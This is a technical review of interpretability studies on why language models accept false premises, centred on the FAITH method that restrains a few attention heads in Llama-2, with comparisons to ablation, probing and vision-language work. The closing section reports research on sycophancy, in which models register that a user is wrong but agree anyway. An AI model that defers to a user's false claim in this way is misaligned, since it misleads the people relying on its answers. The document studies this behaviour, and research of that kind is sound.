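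The published formula for U3 has U1 in place of ℓ, which looks like a sign error. The table shows how well each measure predicted which questions the model would get wrong.

| AUROC | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| U1, one answer | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| U2, several answers | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| U3, semantic | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Part of U3's advantage comes from sorting samples into right and wrong. Suppose a model gives five answers, each with ℓ = −0.5. If one is wrong, U3 is −0.19, and if four are wrong, it is 0.5. The model is equally confident in every answer, but the score rises with the number of wrong ones. U3 therefore predicts errors partly by counting errors the model has just made on the same question.

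Yuan and colleagues suggest that U3 could predict errors without an external knowledge base, but the sorting requires the true answer. The two measures that don't need the true answer do little better than guessing. Their results fit the near-chance result for answer confidence on CREPE and are only weak evidence that models are less certain when they accept a false premise. The search for heads doesn't depend on this evidence.

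### Tracing the question through the layers

A full reply is hard to trace because it contains many tokens. Yuan and colleagues therefore turn each question into a recall test with one blank. After the false-premise question, they add "According to my knowledge, the object linking from subject s via relation r is", with the real subject and relation filled in, and measure how strongly the model predicts the true object. They assume a model that fails this test is also likely to accept the premise in an ordinary reply, but they don't report how often the two results agree.

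Scoring the blank is also more complicated when the answer is a year, because Llama-2 splits numbers into single digits. A true year of 1992 and a false one of 1993 differ only in the last digit, and the paper doesn't specify which digit was scored. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to score the first digit that differs.

To see which words affect the blank, Yuan and colleagues calculate an attribution score for each layer l:

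S_l = | Σ_h A_l^h ⊙ ∂L/∂A_l^h |

A_l^h is the table of attention weights for head h. L is the loss on the blank, which is high when the model gives the true answer a low probability. The derivative ∂L/∂A measures how much the loss would change if an attention weight changed slightly, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. A large attention weight therefore contributes little if changing it barely affects the loss. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.2 contributes 0.1, while a weight of 0.1 with a derivative of 3 contributes 0.3.

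They take the scores for the final token and average them separately over the subject, the false object and the rest of the question. On the Prize questions, they describe three stages:

1. In early layers, most of the influence comes from the false object, and there is more of it when the model goes on to answer wrongly.
2. In middle layers, the emphasis moves to the subject. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to check the fact and counteract the disturbance. It too is stronger when the model answers wrongly.
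3. In late layers, the false object dominates again.

The score does not fully support this interpretation. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so a high score for the false object could mean that attending to it made the true answer either less or more likely. Heads in the same layer can also cancel each other out, for example when contributions of 0.3 and −0.3 add up to zero.

The false object in early layers and the subject in middle layers may both have scored higher on wrongly answered questions simply because all attribution scores tend to grow as the model does worse on a question, whichever words it attends to. The derivative of the loss with respect to the true answer's logit is −0.2 when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.8, and −0.9 when the probability is 0.1. Comparing each part's share of the total attribution for a question would largely remove this effect.

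### Scoring and ranking the heads

The attribution score adds up all the heads in a layer, so it can't identify individual ones. For that, Yuan and colleagues use activation patching on the recall test. The clean run, on the original question, gives the true object O a score of P(O). The masked run has "XX" in place of the false object. When one head takes its value from the masked run and the others stay frozen at their clean values, the true object's score becomes P′(O). The head's influence is the difference:

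E = P′(O) − P(O)

If E is positive, the false object was lowering the true answer's score through that head. Patching each of the 1,024 heads in the 7B model takes 1,026 runs per question, including the clean and masked runs, or about 4.1 million for all 4,004 Movie questions.

To rank the heads across questions, the algorithm counts how many times each head's influence on a question reaches a preset threshold τ, then sorts the heads by that count. Here is an invented example with three heads, two questions and τ = 0.2. The true answer's score in the clean run is 2.0 for the first question and 1.5 for the second.

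| Head | P′ on question 1 | E | P′ on question 2 | E | Times E ≥ 0.2 | Average E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.40 |
| B | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| C | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.08 |

Head A ranks first because it passes the threshold τ on both questions, although B has a larger average effect. B and C tie, even though, on the first question, the false object raised the true answer's score through C. Ranking by frequency favours heads that matter on many questions, which is useful for a repair meant to work on new questions. But it ignores negative effects, and the order depends on τ. With τ = 0.4, A and B would tie. Yuan and colleagues don't give the value they used.

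In the 7B model, a few heads, called false premise heads, had much more influence than the rest. Their influence, averaged over the Movie questions, reached about 0.35. Most of them were in layers 0 to 15, the first half of the network. Yuan and colleagues plot the attention of two, the 23rd head in the second layer and the 16th in the sixth. Both attend mainly to the current token and those just before it.

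### What the influence score leaves out

Holding the other heads at their original values limits what E can detect. If a head's output changes at "1920", no other head can carry that change to the blank, where the model predicts the answer. As Yuan and colleagues describe the procedure, E therefore measures only a head's output at the final token.

This doesn't fit well with their account, in which the heads act around the false object. A head that distorts the year at its own position and affects the answer through later heads would score zero. It is also unclear how a second-layer head that attends only to nearby tokens could carry the year from the question to the blank. The plotted attention covers only the question, though, so these heads may behave differently at the blank.

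Letting the later heads respond to a patch would measure the patched head's full effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises starting with patches that can affect everything later in the model. Researchers can then trace the route with path patching, which lets a change reach only one chosen component. Running the test both with and without the later heads frozen would show how much of a head's effect passes through them.

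Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching can only find components that respond to the difference between two prompts, so the choice of "XX" also affects which heads it finds. "1920" differs from "XX" in being false, but also in being a year and in being normal text. A head that reacts to any year could therefore score highly. "XX" also has to take up as many tokens as the year it replaces, or the later tokens in the two runs won't line up.

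Using 1921 as the replacement would keep the prompt normal and change only whether the premise is true, but it would also put the answer in the prompt, where a head could copy it. A better check would be to run the original test on the sound question too, masking 1921. A head that copies whichever year it finds should have a positive E on the false-premise question and a negative E on the sound one. A head that responds only to false premises should have little influence on the sound question.

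Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that unusual inputs can make this kind of test misleading. They used GPT-2 small, which can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". When they corrupted a name with random noise, one head that earlier research had found helpful appeared harmful. This didn't happen when they replaced the name with another real one. "XX" is less disruptive than random noise, but it could cause a similar error, which matters because Yuan and colleagues were looking for harmful heads.

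Zhang and Nanda also recommend measuring the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers. For the Einstein question, that would be the score of 1921 minus the score of 1920. E uses only the true answer's score, so it would also count a head that changes the scores of all years equally.

### Do the heads cut the false object off from the subject?

Yuan and colleagues conclude from the attention patterns that the error arises because false premise heads focus on nearby tokens and miss the connection between the false object and the subject. For the question about *Dazed and Confused*, such a head would process "1992" without relating it to the film's title.

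Two of the four Movie templates give the year before the title, as in "Who are the main characters in the 1949 film All About Eve?" At "1949" the model has not yet reached the title, so a head's failure to attend to earlier tokens from that position can't explain the error.

The patching experiment also suggests a different explanation. It replaces a head's output with the same head's output from the "XX" run, and the true answer's score rises. If the head attends to nearby tokens in that run too, it still doesn't connect the year to the film. The harm would then come from what the head writes about the false year rather than from a connection it fails to make. Other heads in the same layer can still make that connection, because the heads' outputs are added together.

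These heads may help to assemble the year. Since Llama-2 tokenizes "1992" as four separate digits, some early heads probably have to combine them by attending to neighbouring tokens. Without those heads, the model might not represent the false year clearly enough to be misled by it, but it would have the same trouble with a true year. This is speculation, but it explains why the heads are in early layers and attend locally, without assuming that they are specific to false premises.

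Attention to nearby tokens isn't a reliable sign of error in general. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) reports that certain heads attend more to the previous token when a model's answer is correct. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) examined models that process both images and text, and found no attention feature with a stable relationship to errors. The relationship between attention to the image and errors reversed between two benchmarks.

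Two example heads are also too few without a comparison group. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares the 32 heads in Gemma-3 whose activations best predict sycophancy with the 32 that predict it worst. The best predictors attend mostly to the later part of the conversation, including the user's disagreement, while the worst spread their attention more evenly. Researchers studying false premises would similarly need to compare their heads with others from the same early layers, many of which may also attend locally.

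Researchers could test this directly by changing where a false premise head attends. In questions that name the film first, they could shift some of the head's attention at "1992" to the title and leave everything else unchanged. If the model then recalls the right year more often, the missing connection between the year and the title matters. If only removing the head's output helps, the information the head adds is more likely to be the cause.

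### Other ways to rank heads

Patching every head takes a lot of compute, but researchers have several alternatives. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rate interventions as the strongest evidence of causation but also as compute-intensive. Measurements of size need little compute but show only correlation, while gradients and probes need an intermediate amount of compute. The table compares the options for a model with 1,024 heads.

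| Method | Cost | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch one head at a time | 1,026 runs per question | The false object's effect through that head | Heads that can stand in for each other |
| Knock out one head at a time | 1,024 runs of a test set | Everything the head contributes to the task | Heads that can stand in for each other; whether the role is specific to false premises |
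| Knock out random groups | 100–400 runs of a test set | An estimate of each head's separate contribution | Weaker heads; how heads interact |
| Adjust all heads together | Minutes of fitting, repeated several times | Whether a head helps or hurts, given the others | What the head does |
| Use gradients | One forward and one backward pass per question | The estimated effect of a small change | The effect of a large change |
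| Measure the size of what a head writes | One run per question | How much the head adds | Whether it affects the answer; later layers may cancel it |
| Train a probe on each head | One run per question, plus 1,024 small classifiers | Whether the head's output reveals the label | Whether the model uses the information |

A knockout, or zero ablation, removes everything a head does. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026), knocking out a single head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B cut its accuracy by 81.3 points on maths and 37.9 points on general benchmarks, and the model often began to repeat itself. Bair and colleagues found such "universal heads" mostly in the first two layers of the models that had them, and one of the two heads that Yuan and colleagues plot is also in a second layer. Patching is less likely to pick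 out a universal head by mistake, because a head whose output is the same for "1920" and "XX" gets a score of zero. But a head that responds to the false year can still be important for other tasks.

Bair and colleagues also tested a search that needs less compute. They switched off random groups of heads, recorded the accuracy each time, and estimated each head's contribution with a regression that assumes few heads matter. To compare methods, they looked for five heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for the GSM8K maths benchmark, using 100 questions per evaluation.

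| Search method | Evaluations | Loss of accuracy without the five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated one-by-one search, keeping chosen heads off | 5,120 | 55.4 points |
| Single one-by-one search | 1,024 | 47.9 points |
| Random groups | 300 | 52.4 points |
| Random groups | 100 | 40.6 points |

The random groups did almost as much damage with far fewer evaluations, but they didn't find all the same heads. With 300 evaluations, the random-group top five included only 53% of the top five from the single one-by-one search. Two heads accounted for most of the effect, so the rest of each list mattered less. To find false premise heads this way, researchers would instead have to look for heads whose removal makes the model contest more false premises, and check that it doesn't also contest more true ones.

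Probes often point to a wider set of heads. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) trained a probe on a measure of each head's attention to predict wrong answers. The signal came from many heads and peaked in the middle layers, whereas Yuan and colleagues found a few heads in early layers. Both results can be right, because information about an error may be readable in many places that didn't cause it. The probe also selected no head in the same position in all three models tested, which is unsurprising because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily in separately trained models.

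### Heads that work together

Scoring heads one at a time can miss the most important ones. Suppose two heads carry the false year to the blank, and either is enough to mislead the model. Replacing only one might raise the true answer's score by just 0.1, because the other still misleads the model, so both heads would rank near the bottom. Replacing both might raise the score by 2. If the model is misled only when both heads carry the year, replacing either one fixes the answer, so the search finds both.

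Models can also compensate for a missing component. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which later components made up for about 70% of a removed one's effect. Yuan and colleagues' design has the advantage of freezing later heads so they can't compensate, but freezing doesn't help when two heads already carry the same information. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only individual heads because there are too many combinations. With 1,024 heads, there are 523,776 pairs alone.

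In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) adjust all the heads at once instead of testing combinations. They give each head a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and fit the gates so that the model predicts the right text as well as possible. They do this twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once towards 0. A head that stays on both times helps with the task, one that stays off both times interferes, and one that follows the push is irrelevant.

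Nam and colleagues found that the label "interfering", which false premise heads should receive, was rarely stable in four Llama 3 models on tasks in maths, syntax and common sense. Across ten fits with different random starting points, 14–59% of heads received the label at least once, depending on the model and task, but at most 1.3% received it every time. They conclude that a head can help or hurt depending on which other heads are active. Yuan and colleagues scored each head with all the others at their normal values, so their ranking may change once some of those heads are switched off.

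Zhang and colleagues recommend shortlisting heads with methods that take little compute, such as gradients or probes, and then confirming the shortlist with interventions. A shortlist of 20 heads has only 190 pairs, few enough to patch each pair together. However, a shortlist based on single-head scores would probably leave out the two heads that each carry the false year. Switching off random groups of heads is a better starting point in that case, because some groups include both heads, so each head's score includes part of their joint effect.

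## Restraining the heads and measuring the gain

After ranking the heads, Yuan and colleagues switch off the top few while the model answers a false-premise question, but only at the tokens that state the false fact. The method, which they call FAITH, needs no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### How FAITH works

The outputs of a layer's heads normally sum to a_l. FAITH first multiplies each head's output by a table of ones and zeros:

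a′_l = Σ_h (A^h (x_(l-1) W_V^h) W_O^h) ⊙ M^h

The table M^h has one row for each token in the question. For most heads it contains only ones, so their output doesn't change. For a false premise head, the rows for the false tokens contain zeros. In "Why was the film Dazed and Confused released in 1992?", such a head adds nothing at the digits of "1992" and works as usual at the other tokens. If three heads add (0, 3), (1, 0) and (2, −1) at one of those digits, their total is (3, 2). Restraining the first head changes the total to (3, −1).

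The year stays in the prompt, and heads at later tokens can still read from its position, but the vector there is slightly different.

The search for heads measures each head's output at the final token, while FAITH changes the head's output at the false year. A head could matter at one position and not at the other, so a high rank doesn't guarantee that restraining the head will help. The results below test that separately.

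In the 7B model, which has 1,024 heads, Yuan and colleagues restrain 5. They report this as 0.56% of the heads, but it is 0.49%. In the 13B model, which has 1,600 heads, they restrain 15 for the Movie questions (0.94%) and 20 for the Prize questions (1.25%). They don't explain how they chose these numbers.

A reimplementation of the method has to zero a head's output before the layer's output projection, because that projection mixes the heads together. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared this procedure with the common mistake of zeroing a slice of the layer's output after the mixing. In GPT-2 small, the two procedures' estimates of each head's importance had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

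### How much accuracy improves

Yuan and colleagues compare FAITH with three general methods for making models more truthful:

- **Inference-time intervention (ITI)** shifts the outputs of certain heads in a direction associated with true statements.
- **DoLa** compares the next-word predictions of different layers and favours words that gain support in the later ones.
- **Representation engineering (RepE)** runs the model on two contrasting prompts and uses the difference between their activations to steer it.

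| Correct answers to false-premise questions | Prize, 7B | Movie, 7B | Prize, 13B | Movie, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 14.35% | 46.53% | 4.76% | 24.30% |
| ITI | 23.21% | 39.84% | 5.80% | 37.47% |
| DoLa | 20.68% | 51.52% | 11.54% | 30.20% |
| RepE | 20.89% | 44.73% | 23.63% | 33.64% |
| FAITH | 38.61% | 77.74% | 24.34% | 58.99% |

FAITH raised accuracy by 20 to 35 percentage points. These are large gains for so few heads, although the models still failed most of the Prize questions.

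Restraining randomly chosen heads had almost no effect, leaving accuracy on Movie at 46.18% for the 7B model and 23.88% for the 13B model, so the gain depends on which heads are restrained. A stricter control would draw the random heads from the same layers as the selected ones, and Yuan and colleagues don't say whether theirs did. In GPT-2 small, Huang found that random heads from the same layers as the most important heads had nearly twice the average effect of random heads from the whole model, though both effects were far smaller than that of the most important heads.

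The Movie results also fit better with the idea that the heads add harmful information about the year itself than with the idea that they fail to connect the year to the title. In questions such as "Who are the main characters in the 1949 film All About Eve?", the year comes before the title, so the model can't yet connect the two when it processes the year. FAITH still raised the 7B model's accuracy on this template from 24.1% to 70.5%.

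### Where FAITH barely wins or loses

On the Movie questions, FAITH beat the other methods on all four templates for both models, though by only 2.2 points on one of the 13B model's templates. The Prize results were much less consistent. In this table, X is a person and Y is a prize with the wrong year.

| Prize template | 7B, best other method | 7B, FAITH | 13B, best other method | 13B, FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
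| For what specific contribution was X awarded Y? | 36.7% (ITI) | 62.0% | 21.4% (DoLa) | 30.6% |
| X was awarded Y for what specific reason? | 25.7% (RepE) | 38.4% | 39.2% (RepE) | 18.2% |
| Y was awarded to X for what specific reason? | 19.0% (ITI and DoLa) | 18.1% | 7.4% (RepE) | 9.0% |
| Why was X awarded the Y? | 27.0% (DoLa) | 35.9% | 28.5% (RepE) | 39.6% |

FAITH lost by only two questions out of 237 with the 7B model, but it lost to RepE by 21 points with the 13B model. Across all 1,828 Prize questions for the 13B model, FAITH led RepE by 0.71 points, or 13 questions.

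On the 7B Prize questions, FAITH beat the second-best method, ITI, by 15.40 points. Yuan and colleagues give the margin as 17.72 points, but that is FAITH's lead over RepE. On the Movie questions, the 13B model gained 34.7 points and the 7B model 31.2. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the method works better on smaller models because larger ones are harder to change.

The comparison also favours FAITH because the experimenters specify which tokens are false, and only FAITH uses this information. A fairer baseline would use it too, for example by adding "Check whether 1992 is the right year" to the prompt. Once the doubtful fact is identified, a system could even ask the model directly when the film came out. Each model had already answered such a question correctly for every fact in its test set, so this simpler approach should be right almost every time.

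### Missing tests of sound questions and general ability

The published paper includes no test on questions without false premises and no benchmark of general ability. Yuan and colleagues write that the quality of the answers is unaffected, but they support this only with four sample answers to false-premise questions.

In all four, the restrained model's reply clearly contradicts the premise. One reply gives the release year of *Dazed and Confused* as 1993, "not 1992", so the restrained model can still read the false year. Asked about the main characters in "the 1975 film Family Plot", the restrained model correctly gives the year as 1976 but lists Katharine Ross and Julie Harris among the cast, though neither was in the film. The unrestrained model had made the same mistake. The scoring rule counts the new answer as correct because it contains "1976", despite the errors in the cast.

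Testing the intervention on questions with true premises would require restraining the same heads at a correct year. The heads' early position and local attention suggest that they may help the model process years in general. If so, restraining them could cause the model to misinterpret "1993" or wrongly reject it.

Another repair method shows that these checks are practical. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units in the perceptron layers that contribute to errors in maths and medical questions, then retrained only those units. Their search penalises any choice of units that makes the model worse at questions it already answers correctly. They also tested the repaired models on eight unrelated benchmarks, where the models kept an average of 99.4% of their original performance. RESCUE doesn't deal with false premises, and its method is quite different from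 FAITH's, but both checks would suit FAITH well.

### FAITH has to be told which tokens are false

Experimenters know where the false year is in a template question, but real users don't mark their mistakes. Most of the difficulty is in detecting that a question has a false premise and finding the words responsible, and something else would have to do both before FAITH could help.

Newer interventions have a similar limitation. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how irrelevant text in a prompt lowers accuracy. In four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, they stopped around ten heads from attending to the surrounding context at the last token of the prompt. This recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text, and in separate tests the models could still use helpful context. But someone has to specify which part of the prompt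 is context, and the method can't determine whether that text is relevant.

One way around the problem would be to restrain the heads at every date and name in the question. The system wouldn't need to know which ones were false, but it would also restrain the heads at many true facts. Nobody can tell how much harm that would do without results on questions without false premises.

### Could a probe find the false tokens?

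The probes described so far mostly give one score to a whole question, but a probe can also score each token. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in models' answers. They used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each name or date as supported or not. Their simplest probe is a linear one applied at every token.

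A name or date gets the highest score among its tokens, because often only one of them is wrong. In "born in 2002", for instance, the error may lie only in the last two digits. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) flags every token whose score exceeds a threshold. FAITH could then restrain its heads at those tokens.

On long factual answers, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported names and dates, the probe caught 59% and 65% of the unsupported ones. Lightly retraining the model along with the probe raised these figures to 68% and 72%.

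If a probe worked as well on users' questions as the linear probe did on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, it would find 59% of the false years, and FAITH's gain of 31.2 points for the 7B model on Movie might shrink to about 18 points. If sound questions each contain three names or dates, and each name or date has a 10% chance of a false alarm, FAITH would also interfere with about 27% of them. These rough estimates assume that the false years the probe misses are no different from those it finds.

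False premises may also be harder for such a probe to detect than invented facts. Obeso and colleagues point out that many errors state a wrong relationship between real things. In the Einstein question, for example, Einstein, 1920 and the Nobel Prize in Physics are all real, and only the combination is wrong. But their probes worked almost as well on text written by other models, which suggests that the text doesn't have to come from the model being probed.

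Word order causes another difficulty. In "the 1949 film All About Eve", a probe could detect the error only once the model reaches the title, so FAITH would restrain the heads there instead of at the year. Scores can also be misleading before a sentence has stated its claim. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that common probes produced confident classifications that early, on words such as "the", "city" and "of".

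The model would also have to process the question twice, because most false premise heads have already run by the time the probe produces a score. Obeso and colleagues read activations about 95% of the way through the network, while most of these heads are in the first half. The probe would find the suspect tokens during the first run, and the model would answer during the second with the heads restrained.

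No published test of FAITH seems to use tokens chosen by a probe. Such a test should compare restraining heads with telling the model which words the probe flagged, since restraining heads is worth the extra work only if it does better.

### A similar repair for questions about images

A study of models that take both images and text avoids the need to locate the false words. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, gave three such models prompts that overstate how many objects an image contains. For example, a prompt may say "Describe the four waterlilies in the image" when there are only three. The prompt assumes a fourth flower exists, which is a false premise the model can check against the image.

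The models were LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, each with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers first asked "How many waterlilies are there in the image?" and kept only the images that the model counted correctly. They then overstated the count by one to five.

With two to four objects in the image, the models usually gave the true count but accepted the false one about 20–40% of the time. With more than four objects, they accepted the false count in up to 80–90% of cases, however large the error, and some described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

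To find the heads responsible, Rudman and colleagues knocked out one head at a time and counted how often the model switched from the false number to the true one. They used mean ablation. If H_t is a head's output at token t, and the prompt has T tokens, they replace the output at every token with the average:

μ = (1/T) Σ_t H_t

If a head writes (0, 6), (0, 0) and (3, 0) at three tokens, it now writes their average, (1, 2), at all three. The head can no longer pass on information about a particular word, such as "four". Because the change applies at every token, nobody has to locate the false number.

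Mean ablation is also less disruptive than FAITH's zeroing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing removes both a head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Huang warns that zeroing can put a model in a state it never reached in training, so some of the effect may come from the disruption.

### How many heads to remove

Rudman and colleagues then knocked out the highest-ranked heads together. The table shows how often this made a model switch from the false count to the true one.

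| Heads removed | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 38.9% | 31.2% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| 5 | 73.7% | 66.9% | 73.2% |
| 10 | 83.1% | 3.4% | 77.9% |

Removing more heads helped two of the models, but Qwen2-VL almost completely stopped giving true counts when ten were removed. Each of those ten heads had done some good when removed alone, so scores for single heads didn't predict the effect of removing them together. The researchers suggest that removing so many interfered with the model's ability to write answers at all. Kukreja and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they restrained 20 heads, including some that also help with useful context, and the recovery fell from 57% to 31%. The number of heads may matter just as much in FAITH, but Yuan and colleagues report only one setting for each model and dataset.

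### Results on counting

For their main results, Rudman and colleagues removed three heads from Qwen2-VL and ten from each of the other models. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeats the false count** | | | |
| No intervention | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| Random heads removed | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
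| Selected heads removed | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| **Gives the true count** | | | |
| No intervention | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| Random heads removed | 48.5% | 39.0% | 34.0% |
| Selected heads removed | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| **Answers "How many?" correctly** | | | |
| No intervention | 76.9% | 78.5% | 80.3% |
| Random heads removed | 77.3% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| Selected heads removed | 81.2% | 79.3% | 79.4% |

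The selected heads clearly help spread the false number. Removing them nearly eliminated copying, while removing random heads reduced it by only 2–6 points. The models could still count when asked directly.

Not every avoided error became a correct answer. The share of replies that matched neither the false count nor the true one rose from 12% to 21% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 6% to 26% in Qwen2-VL and from 5% to 19% in Janus-Pro. These replies gave either no number or a different wrong one.

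The repaired models also tend to correct the error without mentioning it. In the published examples, a typical reply is "The image shows two wine glasses", with no comment on the larger number in the prompt. The description is accurate, but a user might not notice that it contradicts the prompt. FAITH's sample answers are better in this respect because they name the mistake.

### Transfer to colour and effects on other tasks

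Rudman and colleagues don't describe a separate set of images for choosing the heads, so the counting results may be somewhat inflated. A colour task is a more independent test. They removed the same heads without a new search and gave the models prompts such as "Describe the purple banana" with a picture of a yellow one.

| | Accepts the false colour, before | Accepts the false colour, after | Gives the true colour, before | Gives the true colour, after |
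|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.0% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 79.7% | 20.3% | 20.3% | 70.1% |
| Janus-Pro | 85.2% | 44.6% | 14.8% | 45.1% |

The remaining replies, 10–16% after the repair, named no colour. The heads evidently do more than copy numbers, but in Janus-Pro they account for only about half of the colour errors.

Since the heads copy from the prompt, removing them could also prevent useful copying. To test this, the researchers asked the models to repeat a sentence if the image contained a certain object. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 100% to 96%, and the other two models' scores didn't change. On MM-Vet, which covers skills such as reading text and spatial reasoning, the changes ranged from −1.7 to +0.2 points. On POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is present, scores stayed the same or rose by one point.

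These results are reassuring, but the study does not report how often the repaired models still give the right count when the prompt states it correctly, which would be the most direct control. It does report that the probability of writing that count as a word fell after the repair, by 18% in LLaVA-OneVision and 32.6% in Qwen2-VL. In Qwen2-VL, the probability of writing it as a digit rose by 13.6%. Part of the change is therefore a switch from "three" to "3", but this may not explain the whole drop.

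### Heads shared by models with the same language model

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL process images differently, but both build on the language model Qwen2. They shared five of their ten most influential heads, including the top two. Two random lists of ten from Qwen2's 784 heads would rarely share even one. The heads therefore probably come from the language model rather than the parts added to handle images. Janus-Pro, which builds on a different language model, had its own set of influential heads.

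As in Yuan and colleagues' work, many of the heads were in early layers. Seven of LLaVA-OneVision's top ten were in the first layer, as were five of Qwen2-VL's. But the heads shared no attention pattern. LLaVA-OneVision's top head attended mostly to nearby text, Janus-Pro's attended mostly to the image, and Qwen2-VL's attended to some of both. Local attention therefore doesn't identify these heads either.

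Given these similarities, mean ablation at every token may be worth trying on text-only false premises, where it would not require knowing which words are false, as FAITH does. But in the image tasks, the image contains the right answer, and after the repair all three models attended more to the image, with the largest increase in LLaVA-OneVision. A model that reads "Albert Einstein was awarded the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics for what reason?" has to recall the right year from memory, and removing heads at every token might interfere with that recall too.

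## Telling heads that spread the false premise from heads that signal the error

Switching off a few attention heads made Llama-2 challenge more false premises. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off heads that respond to falsehoods made the model agree with false claims far more often. Anyone repairing a model therefore needs to know which kind of head they have found, and that depends on why the model accepts the falsehood.

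### Three accounts of why a model accepts a falsehood

One explanation for why a model accepts a false premise is that it doesn't detect the error. It may store the year of Einstein's prize but never compare it with the 1920 in the question. Another is that the model detects the error, but later processing overrides the signal. Yuan and colleagues propose a third, in which the false text disturbs recall, so "1920" in the question makes it harder for the model to retrieve "1921".

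| Account | What a probe should find when the model accepts a false premise | What switching off heads should do |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected error | Nothing that separates the question from a sound one | Little, because no head carries an error signal |
| Overridden signal | A sign that the premise is false, at least in some layers | More acceptance if the heads carry the signal, less if they override it |
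| Disturbed recall | A weaker trace of the true fact than without the false text | Better recall if the heads carry the false text |

The accounts can be combined, and different questions may fail for different reasons. For example, when Minerva-7B replied wrongly, the true answer was usually readable from its activations, but the probe detected the falsehood less often, so the model may have failed to detect some errors.

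### Heads that respond to false statements

Most of the head-level evidence for the override account comes from studies of sycophancy. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied twelve open-weight models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey turned trivia questions into two tasks that used different facts. In the sycophancy task, a user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each task has versions with right and wrong answers.

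Pandey scored each head by how much its average output changed between the two versions:

importance = ‖average output with wrong answers − average output with right answers‖

If a head writes (3, 1) on average when the answer is wrong and (0, −3) when it is right, the difference is (3, 4) and the importance is 5.

Pandey then ranked the heads separately for each task and compared the top heads on the two lists. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same, whereas two random sets of 15 would share about one. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. The overlap in Gemma stayed at 13 of 15 when Pandey replaced the true/false task with another that required judging correctness, but fell to 5 of 15 when the replacement didn't require this. Some of the overlap therefore comes from heads that are active in many tasks, but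 most of it seems to depend on judging whether something is right.

Pandey set the output of all 13 shared heads to zero to find out what they do. Gemma's agreement with wrong users rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual judgements only went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the model registers the error but agrees anyway, and that these heads control deference rather than knowledge.

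The experiment is good evidence that the heads help Gemma resist a wrong user. It is weaker evidence that they detect false statements, because removing that ability should also have lowered factual accuracy. Either other heads can detect false statements too, or these heads do something narrower, such as pushing the model towards "no". Pandey found some support for the narrower reading. In Gemma, the direction the two tasks share raises the scores of words such as "neither" and "nothing", and the opposite direction raises the scores of "yup" and "agreed".

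If silencing the heads removes the model's tendency to answer "no", the model might agree with every user, right or wrong. The factual test wouldn't reveal this, because it contains no user to agree with. Comparing how often the model agrees with right and wrong users, before and after silencing the heads, would reveal it.

Stable accuracy is also uninformative for Qwen3-8B, which scored 50% on the factual test both before and after Pandey silenced its shared heads. Guessing would give the same score if the test was balanced between true and false statements, as the rest of the design suggests.

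### Why the effect is the opposite of FAITH's

FAITH's large gains are consistent with Gemma's increased agreement with wrong users, because FAITH appears to remove heads that spread the false information, while Pandey appears to have removed heads that help the model reject it.

The sign of Yuan and colleagues' influence score separates harmful heads from helpful ones. But Pandey's importance score is a length, which can't be negative, so it doesn't distinguish heads that promote an objection from heads that suppress one.

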